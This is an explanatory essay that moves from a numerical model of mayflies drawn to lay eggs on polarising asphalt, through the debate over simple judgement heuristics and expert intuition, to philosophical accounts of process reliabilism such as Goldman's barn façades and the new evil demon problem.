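Here b is the share of surfaces that are water. F is the share of dry surfaces that the mayfly accepts, and M is the share of water surfaces that it rejects. Compared with flying on, L is what it loses by laying on a dry surface, and H is what it gains by laying on water. K is the loss from maintaining the sense organ. The first term is the benefit of avoiding dry surfaces, and the second is the loss from missing water.

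Suppose half the surfaces are water and a female that flies on has a 50% chance of getting her eggs into water later. L and H are then both half a batch of eggs. Ignore K, and let the strength of polarisation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for dry ground and on 2 for water. The best threshold is halfway between them, at 1, where she accepts 16% of dry surfaces and rejects 16% of water:

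0.5 × 0.5 × 0.84 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.17

A female that ignores the cue saves 50% of her eggs on average, so one that uses it saves 67%.

If asphalt covers all the dry ground and its polarisation is centred on 3, the female accepts 98% of the asphalt but rejects 16% of the water. The left side of the condition falls to about −0.03, and she saves only 47% of her eggs. She would do better to ignore the cue, because her rule rejects water more often than asphalt. No other single threshold would beat ignoring it either, since asphalt's polarisation exceeds any given level more often than water's does.

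An upper limit would help in the paved environment, where a female that laid only on surfaces between 1 and 2.5 would save 56% of her eggs. But before the asphalt came, the same limit would have reduced her success from 67% to 60%, because the strongest reflections came from water. In this example, selection would therefore have removed an upper limit.

If a female uses a fixed threshold, asphalt must replace about five-sixths of the dry surfaces before her rule becomes worse than ignoring the cue. If she instead compares surfaces and picks the more strongly polarised one, a single road is enough to make the rule worse. Using the same bell curves, she would pick water over bare ground 92% of the time, but water over asphalt only 24% of the time, compared with 50% if she chose at random. The mayflies near Budapest may well make such comparisons, since a black sheet of a few square metres drew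 all the mayflies swarming over the road within tens of metres.

### Learning, selection and decline

An animal can learn to avoid a trap only if it survives the mistake and has another chance to choose. A mayfly that has laid thousands of eggs on a road has little opportunity to learn, and its offspring are dead. Mayflies would have to escape the trap through selection, which requires some females to be less attracted to asphalt and to pass this on. Enough eggs must also reach water in the meantime to sustain the population.

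In the numerical example, a female that ignored polarisation would save 50% of her eggs instead of 47%, so selection for ignoring the cue would be weak. An upper limit on the polarisation she accepted would help more, but only if some females already had one or a mutation produced it. A trap can therefore cause heavy losses even when selection cannot easily remove the response to it.

Some populations adapt to such changes. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported in 2006 that Australian black snakes from places with introduced cane toads, which are poisonous, were less willing to eat toads and more resistant to their poison than snakes from toad-free places. Phillips and Shine could not teach inexperienced snakes to avoid the toads, which suggests that the difference in behavior came from selection rather than learning.

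Selection can also lead a population into a trap. In 2018 Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan described how butterflies in a Nevada meadow had evolved to lay their eggs on plantain, which had arrived with cattle ranching. Their caterpillars survived better on plantain than on their original host plant. When ranching stopped, grass grew over the plantain and the population died out. Butterflies that laid on the original host later recolonised the meadow.

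A population that prefers a poor habitat can have more trouble recovering as it shrinks. In a 2001 model by Hanna Kokko and William Sutherland, the preferred habitat is poor and has limited room. While the population is large, crowding forces some animals into the good habitat, where they breed successfully. As the population shrinks, a larger share of the survivors find room in the poor habitat, and breeding success falls further. This applies more to animals that compete for space, such as territorial birds, than to mayflies, because an entire swarm can lay its eggs on one road.

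In *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of selection against insects attracted to artificial polarising surfaces in western Mexico. They compared four localities with increasing exposure to artificial polarisation, estimated from the number of cars in satellite images (0, 10, 137 and 257). If such selection had occurred, insects in the more exposed localities should have been less attracted to these surfaces.

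At five sites in each locality, the researchers put four trays next to natural water. Two were green and polarised light strongly, and two had a steel plate on the bottom and polarised it weakly. One tray of each kind was dry and the other was filled with water, so the researchers could separate attraction to polarised light from attraction to water. Some species preferred the strongly polarising trays, others responded more to water or colour, and most of the species at each locality did not visit the trays at all. Behaviour differed little between the localities, contrary to the prediction.

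Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues suggest that selection may be weak, that the insects may rely more on other cues, or that they may already have ways of avoiding such traps. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The researchers recorded 130 males and only six females, and analysed only the males, which were mostly perching, patrolling and chasing one another. A female that lays her eggs by a dry tray loses them, while a male that perches there may lose little, so selection could act on females without appearing in these results. The researchers also studied only one locality at each level of exposure, so other differences between the localities could have hidden an effect.

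## Simple rules and expert intuition, 1974 to 2015

Since the 1970s, psychologists have disagreed about whether the simple rules people use to make judgments mostly help or mostly mislead them. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics that are useful in general but sometimes lead to severe and predictable errors. In their first example, people use sharpness as a cue to distance because distant objects usually look less sharp than near ones. As a result, they tend to overestimate distances in haze, when everything looks blurred, and underestimate them in very clear air.

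### Answering an easier question

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge probabilities in a similar way. Someone asked how likely a shy, tidy man is to be a librarian will consider how closely he resembles a typical librarian. Tversky and Kahneman called this heuristic representativeness and described two others: availability, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and anchoring, which is starting from an initial number and adjusting it too little. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed a more general model called attribute substitution, in which a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one instead. The answer to the easier question serves as a cue to the harder one.

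Tversky and Kahneman describe a study that shows this substitution directly. Participants read descriptions of a student teacher's practice lesson. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later, both as percentiles. The two groups gave the same answers. But one lesson is weak evidence about a career, so the predictions should have been closer to average. If lesson quality correlated with later success at 0.3, for example, a lesson at the 90th percentile would justify a prediction of about the 65th.

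In another experiment, participants read short personality descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. Some participants learned that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others learned the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given description belongs to an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the first group as in the second. If a description is twice as common among engineers as among lawyers, the correct probabilities are 82% and 46%. Participants gave essentially the same estimates in both conditions.

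Participants used the base rate when they had no description, answering 70% in one condition and 30% in the other. When they read about "Dick", a well-liked married man of high ability, they answered 50% in both conditions, although the description contained nothing that would distinguish an engineer from a lawyer.

However, when Gerd Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank let participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves in 1988, the participants' estimates reflected the base rate more closely. Some of the original neglect of base rates may therefore have come from participants who did not believe the descriptions were drawn at random, or did not think about it.

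Gigerenzer became the best-known critic of this research. In *Homo Heuristicus*, he and Brighton object that "representativeness" is a label and not a model, because nobody has specified how to compute the resemblance. Psychologists have used it to explain both why people expect black after a run of reds at roulette and why they expect a basketball player who has just scored several times to score again. These are opposite expectations, so the label alone predicts neither. Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers can measure representativeness by asking people, and don't need to define it in advance. This works for a particular set of descriptions, but researchers can't use it to predict which resemblance people will judge by in a new task.

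The evidence for availability has a different problem. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of five consonants, including R and K, is more common as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people wrongly chose the first position for most of the five, perhaps because words are easier to recall by their first letter. But most consonants are more common in first position, so answering "first" for every consonant would usually be right. The researchers had picked five exceptions. When Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a larger sample of letters in 1998, neither the number of words people could recall nor the speed of recall predicted their estimates.

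### Overconfidence and the choice of questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that the overconfidence found in many studies came largely from how researchers chose their questions. In a typical study, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and state how confident they are, from 50% to 100%. Many studies had found that average confidence exceeded the share of correct answers. The paper proposed a test of its explanation based on Brunswik's representative design.

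Their theory uses a single cue to explain both a person's answer and their confidence in it. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger but doesn't know either population. They might consider whether either has a football team in the top league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, when only one of a pair had such a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. A person who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident.

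The 91% confidence is accurate if the questions are a fair sample of city pairs. If an examiner picks questions so that the team points to the wrong city half the time, the same person will be right only 50% of the time but still feel 91% confident. Examiners are more likely to ask a misleading question, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, than to ask about Berlin and Rome.

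In the first experiment, 80 students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about city size. For the city questions, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used every possible pair.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, selected | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 |
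| City pairs, randomly sampled | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |

The students' confidence in their answers to the city questions matched their accuracy on average, but not at every level of confidence. When they were completely certain, they were correct 90.8% of the time, but underconfidence in the answers they were less sure of offset this. Warning students about overconfidence did not reduce it, and offering a prize slightly increased their confidence without improving their answers.

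The two sets also differed in subject and difficulty. To check whether the subject mattered, Gigerenzer and colleagues chose 50 city questions that were as difficult as the general-knowledge ones, and students were about as overconfident on both. This rules out the subject as the explanation, but how much of the effect comes from the difficulty of the questions remains unclear.

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, went further and argued that most so-called errors of this kind do not violate probability theory, partly because confidence in a single answer is different from an estimate of how many answers are right. The students did seem to treat the two differently. Their estimates of how many of the 50 general-knowledge questions they had answered correctly were off by only about one on average. But a second experiment makes it harder to dismiss overconfidence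 in this way. The researchers told 97 new students that the percentage of correct answers at each confidence level should match that level. The students were still overconfident on the selected questions, by 14.4 or 16.4 points depending on the response scale. Frequency estimates can also be wrong. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman cite, people heard lists of men's and women's names and wrongly judged that the sex with the more famous names was the more numerous.

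The second experiment also found some overconfidence on randomly sampled city questions, of 3.7 points on one scale and 1.8 on the other. The 3.7-point result is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Harvey (1997) concluded from later work that some overconfidence remains even with representative questions. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed studies of two-choice questions and reached conclusions more favourable to Gigerenzer's side. They found very little support for a general bias towards overconfidence, and difficulty alone could not explain the difference they found between selected and representative questions.

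Researchers had also treated the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows as questions get harder, as a sign of faulty thinking. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the conditions for this effect mathematically and concluded that judges of all types will almost always show it. The effect is therefore weak evidence of how a particular person thinks. Together, these studies suggest that the selection of questions produced much, but probably not all, of the overconfidence in two-choice tests.

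### Take The Best

In 1996, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein turned this idea of judging by one cue into an exact procedure called Take The Best. It infers which of two objects has more of some quality, using cues that are either present or absent:

1. Look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that one object has and the other lacks.
3. Choose the object that has it.

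A cue's validity here is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs in which it distinguishes the two objects. A cue can therefore be very valid but rarely useful. Being the national capital, for example, can help only with pairs that include the capital.

Suppose the shopper is choosing the sweeter of two fruits and ranks softness first, then redness, then smell. Fruit A is soft, but it is green and has no smell. Fruit B is hard, but red and fragrant. A shopper using Take The Best chooses A on softness alone and ignores the other cues. A shopper who adds up weighted cues uses all three. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1, A scores 4 and B scores 3, so both methods favor A. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, A scores 3 and B scores 4, so the weighted sum favors B.

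Take The Best always agrees with a weighted sum if both rank the cues in the same order and each weight is larger than all the later weights combined. The weights 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, but 3, 2 and 2 do not. Three cues allow eight kinds of fruit, which form 28 pairs. With the weights 3, 2 and 2, the two methods give opposite answers only for the pair above, and the weighted sum is tied for two other pairs.

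Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared Take The Best with other methods in 20 environments. One task, for example, was to decide which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, estimates the best weight for every cue from known cases. Tallying gives all cues equal weight and counts those in favour of each object. The Minimalist rule works like Take The Best but looks up cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

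| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take The Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate on the cases used to set its weights, but Take The Best was more accurate on new cases. Many researchers had assumed that simple rules save effort but reduce accuracy. When Gigerenzer's team asked audiences of decision theorists to guess the result, nobody picked Take The Best.

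Take The Best's advantage over regression is only three percentage points, averaged over very different tasks. The researchers had also reduced numerical cues to yes or no, which discards information that regression could have used. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues found that a neural network and other flexible methods did better than Take The Best once they could learn from more than about 40% of the cities. Henry Brighton pointed out that this comparison had tested the methods partly on cities they had already learned from. When he tested them only on new cities, Take The Best was ahead at every sample size.

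### Why ignoring cues can improve prediction

A method that learns from few cases can mistake accidents in those cases for real patterns. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of simple rules by dividing prediction error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If many shoppers each learn a rule from their own small sample of fruit, bias is how far the average of their rules is from the truth. Variance is how much the rules differ between shoppers because their samples differ. Noise is the error that would remain even with a perfect rule.

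Suppose smell deserves a weight of 0.2. A shopper who ignores it gives it a weight of 0, which is a bias of 0.2 and a squared error of 0.04. Another shopper estimates the weight from n fruits. The estimate is correct on average, with a variance of 1/n. With ten fruits, its expected squared error is 0.10, so ignoring smell is better. With 100 fruits, the expected error falls to 0.01, so estimating the weight is better. The two shoppers' errors are equal at 25 fruits.

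Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to 30 noisy temperature readings whose true pattern was a cubic curve. A quadratic curve is too simple to match that pattern, but it predicted better than a curve of degree ten, which could have matched the pattern but also fitted the noise.

Take The Best reduces variance mainly by ignoring how the cues relate to one another. A more thorough version recalculates the validity of each remaining cue using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. This always fits known cases at least as well, but each new calculation uses fewer pairs and so is less certain. The thorough version predicted worse than Take The Best on the German cities, but it predicted better in one artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, even though Take The Best had no bias there.

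Investment is a similar case. Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 optimising methods with dividing the money equally among the investments. The optimising methods used ten years of data to estimate how each investment would perform, but none consistently earned better returns than equal division. They calculated that with 25 investments, the standard optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data to do better.

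Todd and Gigerenzer also argue that simple rules should cope well with a changing environment, because the most important cues are likely to stay important. The 20 comparisons are weak evidence for this, because the known and new cases came from the same data. They show that Take The Best can handle small samples, but they don't test how it performs when cues stop predicting what they used to.

A rule that decides on one cue is very vulnerable if that cue fails. Suppose three cues always distinguish the two fruits, are right 90%, 80% and 80% of the time, and make their errors independently. Take The Best is then right 90% of the time, and following the majority of the cues is right 93% of the time. If the first cue reverses and is right only 10% of the time, Take The Best also falls to 10%, but the majority is still right 67% of the time. To recover, Take The Best would need new information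 about the target so that it could reorder its cues.

### Choosing and ordering the cues

Take The Best is simple to use, but somebody first has to choose the cues and put them in order. Todd and Gigerenzer begin with a procedure that classifies heart attack patients with at most three questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient younger than 62.5 is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if the heart is beating unusually fast. A doctor can apply this in moments, but researchers first had to measure many more variables in patients whose outcomes they knew. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that constructing such a procedure can take a lot of computation.

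Their main reply is that a rough order is often good enough. The Minimalist rule used no order and was right in 65% of new cases, compared with 71% for Take The Best. Someone who knows little about the validity of the cues can also change the stopping rule and continue until two cues favour the same object. Natalia Karelaia showed in 2006 that this works well almost regardless of the order, as long as cues are easy to look up. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that many people do this when a task is new to them.

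This reply addresses the order of the cues better than their selection. Even the Minimalist rule requires knowing which way each cue points, and in all 20 environments researchers had already put together a list of plausible cues. A shopper in an unfamiliar market has no such list and may not think of softness.

The cues people notice first may not be the most valid. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people think a traffic accident is more likely just after passing an overturned car, and that seeing a house on fire probably affects their estimate of the risk of fire more than reading about one does. Such events are memorable, but that does not make them good evidence of how often accidents happen.

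Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the most accessible cue can be a reasonable place to start. For example, rival red deer stags first compare their roars, then walk alongside each other, and fight only if neither gives way. Fighting is the most valid cue to which stag is stronger, but it comes last because it is dangerous and requires close contact. This order works because roaring and walking carry some information about strength, rather than merely being easy to notice, and because the stags can go on to a better cue if the first ones settle nothing.

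The defenders of simple rules also rely on people learning cue validities from experience. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting assumed that people who have often met a cue and its target have a fairly accurate sense of how the two are correlated, since memory records frequencies with little effort. They called this assumption bold, and a study that Tversky and Kahneman cite shows how it can fail. Loren and Jean Chapman gave people the diagnoses of imaginary mental patients, each with a drawing the patient had supposedly made. Participants reported that suspicious patients often drew peculiar eyes, even when the correlation in the data was negative, because suspicion and peculiar eyes seem to belong together.

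### Where experience teaches valid cues

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, the cases a person learns from match the ones they will later judge, and feedback is accurate. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, late or misleading, or the cases do not match. Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer developed the idea in 2015 by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply what they have learned. The more the two settings differ, the less reliable a person's experience is, even if they have a lot of it.

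Hogarth's best-known example is a physician in a New York hospital in the early 20th century who was famous for recognising typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. He felt patients' tongues, going from bed to bed without washing his hands, and announced which patients were developing the disease. Many of them had it a week or two later because he had infected them.

The physician received plenty of feedback, and it nearly always confirmed his diagnosis. His diagnoses correlated with the disease because he was spreading it with his hands as he examined patients. More such experience would only have made him more certain. He could have discovered the mistake by washing his hands, or by checking what happened to patients he had not touched.

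Missing outcomes can mislead people in a less dramatic way. Suppose 80% of all applicants for a job would do well, and a manager chooses among them using a completely uninformative interview. About 80% of the people hired will do well, and the manager may credit the interview. About 80% of the rejected applicants would have done well too, but the manager never sees them work.

Tversky and Kahneman describe an example from flight training. Instructors had noticed that trainees usually landed worse after being praised for an excellent landing, and better after being harshly criticized for a poor one. They concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But an unusually good landing is partly luck, so the next one is likely to be worse whatever the instructor says. Similarly, the landing after an unusually bad one is likely to be better. The instructors drew the wrong conclusion even though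 they had watched many landings and seen each result immediately.

Expert intuition can also be accurate. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses, and was impressed by how well they could judge a situation without comparing options. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns, for instance, could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed it. In interviews, the nurses described cues that were missing from the medical literature, including some that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

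Kahneman had studied people whose intuition was much less reliable, such as interviewers who select recruits. He and Klein expected to disagree, but in a joint article in 2009 they settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

- The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things the expert can observe and what happens later.
- The expert must have had enough opportunity to learn these cues, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

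Chess masters and many firefighters meet both conditions. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts fail the first, because the available cues are too weak or unstable for practice to help much. The outcome need not be certain, though. Poker involves a great deal of chance, but the odds are stable, so players can learn to judge them well.

The conditions can also hold for one part of a job and not another. A psychotherapist sees immediately how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never find out how the patient is doing years later. Kahneman and Klein would therefore trust the therapist's intuition about the conversation more than the therapist's long-term prognosis.

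The first condition is difficult for the expert to check, because a relationship that was stable in the past may not continue. A nurse who moves from treating newborns to treating adults brings along cues that may now be misleading. The second condition may also be too weak. The Chapmans' participants had all the data they needed to learn the correct relationship, but they still reported the one they expected.

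### What confidence depends on

Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, since people without real skill often feel confident too. Tversky and Kahneman had given one reason in 1974. Confidence depends mainly on how well the evidence fits the conclusion, and much less on how valid it is. A description that closely matches the stereotype of a librarian makes people very sure that the person described is one, even if the description is short, unreliable or out of date.

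People are also more confident when cues agree, which can mislead them if the cues repeat the same information. Suppose two cues each correlate with the target at 0.5. If they are uncorrelated with each other, the best combination of the two correlates with the target at 0.71. If they correlate with each other at 0.8, the best combination reaches only 0.53, barely more than one cue alone. But the correlated cues will agree more often, so a judge who uses them is likely to feel more certain but be less accurate.

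The confidence people express also depends partly on how researchers ask about it. Tversky and Kahneman report that when people gave ranges they believed had a 98% chance of containing a quantity, such as a share index, the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time. In another study, one group named values they thought had a 10% chance of being too high or too low, and a second group estimated the odds for those values. The first group was overconfident and the second was too cautious.

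Koriat (2018) examined whether people can tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. They usually seem able to, since they are more confident when they are right, but representative questions are mostly ones that people tend to answer correctly. On questions that most people get wrong, Koriat found that people were more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one. Confidence appears to follow whichever answer the familiar cues support, so it indicates accuracy only where those cues are valid.

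People could find out how far to trust their confidence by recording how sure they are of each prediction and counting how many come true at each level of confidence. Tversky and Kahneman point out that hardly anyone does this naturally, so someone might never discover that only half of the predictions they were 90% sure of came true. Weather forecasters are an exception, because they state probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained. Studies have found that their probabilities of rain closely match the actual frequencies.

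## What philosophers mean by a reliable process, from 1976

Unlike weather forecasters, most people do not know how often their judgements turn out right. Philosophers have asked whether that frequency still determines which beliefs a person is justified in holding. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot show that it does. This view, called process reliabilism, makes justification depend on a frequency. A frequency has to be calculated over a set of cases, called a reference class, and much of the later dispute has been about which class to use.

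### Goldman's proposal

Goldman wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using terms, such as "good grounds", that already assume an answer. He argued that earlier attempts had failed because they placed no condition on what causes a belief. One of them counted a belief as justified if it could not be false. Since mathematical theorems cannot be false, any belief in one would be justified, even if someone reached it through confused reasoning.

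He then compared good and bad causes of belief. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and sound reasoning mostly lead to truth. More reliable processes also seem to make beliefs more justified. Someone who has had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpsed it from far away, and people make fewer mistakes about things they have seen well.

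A process, in Goldman's sense, is a general procedure that turns inputs, such as experiences and earlier beliefs, into new beliefs. It has to be general because a single judgment is either right or wrong, so only a kind of judging can be right 80% of the time. Reasoning needs a different test from perception because perfect logic can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman asked only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly gives true beliefs when its inputs are true.

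He did not say how reliable a process must be, except that it need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. He also acknowledged that a series of reliable steps may be unreliable as a whole. If each of seven steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all seven are right only 48% of the time.

Goldman did not require believers to know that their process is reliable, but he thought that ignoring evidence against it could leave a belief unjustified. He imagined a man, Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. Jones has excellent reason to trust them but goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. His memory is reliable, yet these beliefs seem unjustified. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have had no other reliable process available (in Jones's case, weighing his parents'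 testimony) that would have led him to give up the belief. The condition would count against a doctor who ignores a warning that a test has stopped working, but not against one who never received the warning.

### A good process in a misleading place

In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), Goldman had already described how surroundings can affect whether someone knows something. In his example, Henry is driving through the countryside and naming what he sees for his son. He has excellent eyesight, looks carefully and correctly identifies a barn. Most people would say he knows it is a barn. But suppose the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry is unaware of this and happens to be looking at a real barn. Goldman thought most people would then no longer say he knows it is a barn.

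Henry's evidence is the same in both versions, and in both a real barn causes his belief. Goldman's explanation was that to know something, a person must be able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. Nobody has to rule out every conceivable alternative, such as that the world began five minutes ago. But the many façades nearby make it a relevant alternative that this object is a façade too, and Henry could not tell the difference from the road.

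It is less clear how near the façades have to be. Goldman asked whether they would still matter if they stood only in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there. On one view, Henry's circumstances settle which alternatives are relevant. On another, it also depends on the person who says Henry knows, such as whether they have just been discussing Descartes. Goldman was attracted to the second view but did not commit to it. If it is right, two people can agree about every barn and façade in the district and still give different answers about whether Henry knows.

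The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the one at hand, from global reliability, which concerns all or many uses of a process. Henry's eyesight is globally reliable but locally unreliable for recognising barns in this district. He is like a shopper who learned to judge by colour in orchard A and then buys from orchard B. Goldman used both kinds of reliability in his account of knowledge in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986).

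### A process that always fails

The façades seem to deprive Henry of knowledge but not of justification, since his grounds are as good as before. A harder question is whether a belief can be justified when the process that produced it always fails. Stewart Cohen published a first version of the best-known case of this kind with Keith Lehrer in 1983, and developed it in *Justification and truth* (1984).

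In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham illustrates the problem with two women. Norma is walking around a park, and her beliefs about what she sees are reliably true. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but is floating in a vat while a computer feeds them to her. Her beliefs about her surroundings are almost entirely false, and she has no way of finding out.

If justification requires a process that is reliable in the believer's own environment, Vicki's beliefs are unjustified. Yet she responds to her experience just as sensibly as Norma does. Philosophers call this conflict the new evil demon problem, after the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz concluded in 1999 that reliability has nothing to do with justification. Thomas Senor and Jack Lyons instead accept that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified. Philosophers who accept this usually grant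 that she is rational to hold them, and suspect that people who think her beliefs are justified are confusing rationality with having a good way of reaching the truth.

Vicki's situation is an extreme version of a change that leaves a system's inputs the same but breaks their link to the target. If justification depends only on what a believer could notice, the two women are equally justified, so justification does not help predict which of them is right.

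### Where the process must be reliable

Goldman had considered the opposite case in 1979, in which a benevolent demon makes people's wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable in their world. He was unsure whether their beliefs would be justified, and he suggested two ways of denying it. One was to judge reliability only in environments that nobody has arranged to fit or frustrate people's beliefs. Graham objects that people arrange their environments all the time. Someone who turns on a light at night makes their eyesight more reliable, and this does not make the beliefs they form by sight any less justified.

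Goldman's other suggestion was to judge every process by how reliable it is in the actual world. Vicki's beliefs are then justified, because perception is reliable there. But Goldman noticed that wishful thinking could be reliable in the actual world too, if a demon who had so far been idle were about to start granting wishes. He concluded that people's judgments about justification depend on which processes they believe to be reliable, rather than on which ones are.

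In 1986 he developed this into a theory that required a process to be reliable in "normal worlds", the possible worlds that share the general features people believe the actual world to have. He abandoned the theory two years later, partly because it was unclear whose beliefs, and which of them, should define normality. He also described aliens who perceive their surroundings by "clairvoyance waves" as accurately as humans do by light. Clairvoyance doesn't work in the actual world or in any world people would consider normal, but the aliens' beliefs seem as justified as anyone's. The same example counts against using the actual world as the standard.

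In 2003, Tyler Burge proposed judging a perceptual system's reliability in the conditions where it acquired its ability to represent things, which he called its normal conditions. Vicki's perception and the aliens' clairvoyance are both reliable in the conditions that formed them, although Vicki is no longer in hers. The table compares the verdicts.

| Where the process must be reliable | Vicki | Clairvoyant aliens |
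|---|---|---|
| The believer's own world | Unjustified | Justified |
| The actual world | Justified | Unjustified |
| Normal worlds | Justified | Unjustified |
| The conditions that formed the process | Justified | Justified |

Graham agrees with Burge's verdicts but asks why success in one environment should count in another. The Scottish banknotes in his wallet would buy coffee in Glasgow, but that doesn't make them worth anything in a New Jersey café. His own account starts from biological functions. A malformed heart that can't pump blood still has the function of pumping it, since it exists partly because earlier hearts pumped blood. If perception likewise exists because it reliably produced true beliefs in the past, then it works normally when it works as it did then, even in a place where it no longer reliably produces true beliefs.

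Graham uses this to distinguish grades of warrant, his term for justification in a broad sense. Vicki's perception is working normally, which gives her the lowest grade. Norma has a higher grade because her conditions are normal too. A still higher grade requires that the belief could not easily have been false, and Henry's belief about the barn fails that requirement.

By the same reasoning, a mayfly that lays her eggs on asphalt is also working normally. The standard therefore explains how a mechanism came about, but doesn't show that it works today. The standard can also be hard to apply. Bullock and Todd point out in *Made to Measure* that a mechanism is usually adapted to a past environment, which researchers cannot identify by measuring the present one. A mechanism that an individual has calibrated by learning is an exception, because the relevant environment may be recent.

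A process may be unreliable even in the conditions that formed it. In one of Burge's examples, a rabbit's sense of danger may be mostly wrong in those conditions, because fleeing needlessly harms the rabbit much less than missing a predator. Burge concludes that such a sense can make fleeing practical for the rabbit without justifying a belief that danger is present.

### Two worlds at once

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2002 that both verdicts on Vicki are correct. On his view, which he calls indexical reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process behind it is "actually reliable". The word "actually" can refer to the speaker's world, in which case Vicki's beliefs are justified, or to Vicki's own world, in which case they are not. Comesaña considered this better than giving "justified" two senses, since "here" can refer to different places without having a separate sense for each.

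Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon*, object that Robert Stalnaker's theory of meaning, which Comesaña relies on, does not produce the two readings Comesaña needs. Suppose someone in our world says that Vicki's perception is actually reliable. In Stalnaker's theory, the sentence ordinarily expresses the proposition that her kind of perception is reliable in our world, which is true. It can also express a second proposition, which is true in a world if the sentence would be true when used there. Because the sentence is true when used in our world, the second proposition is also true here, but Comesaña needed a reading that is false here.

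Ball and Blome-Tillmann add that Stalnaker's theory does not usually make both readings available in the same conversation. Zaar (2024), in *A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism*, concludes that the view is untenable until someone explains how "actually reliable" can work this way without giving "justified" two meanings. Faria (2017), in *Dois exorcismos para afastar o novo gênio maligno*, prefers an account based on normal conditions.

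These objections are about the meaning of words and don't affect the facts about reliability. Someone can say, without any theory of "actually", that Vicki's way of forming beliefs is reliable in Norma's world and unreliable in Vicki's own. This doesn't settle whether her beliefs are justified, but anyone deciding whether to rely on her reports only needs to know that her way of forming beliefs is unreliable in her own world.

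### One judgement, many reliabilities

Even within a single world, the same act of judging belongs to many kinds of process. Suppose Henry identifies 10,000 objects on a long journey, 1,000 of which look like barns. He passes 500 of the objects in the façade district, where 50 look like barns but only five are. Everything that looks like a barn elsewhere is one, and Henry's only mistakes are to identify the 45 façades as barns. The table shows how often he is right.

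| Description of the process | Whole journey | Façade district |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying things by sight | 99.6% | 91% |
| Calling something a barn because it looks like one | 95.5% | 10% |

All four figures correctly describe the judgement Henry made when he saw the real barn. A process described narrowly enough to cover only that judgement is 100% reliable. Goldman acknowledged this difficulty in 1979. He thought people ordinarily have broad kinds of process in mind, and he suggested that the relevant processes should accept inputs with any content. This would exclude, for example, a process of believing whatever the Pope asserts.

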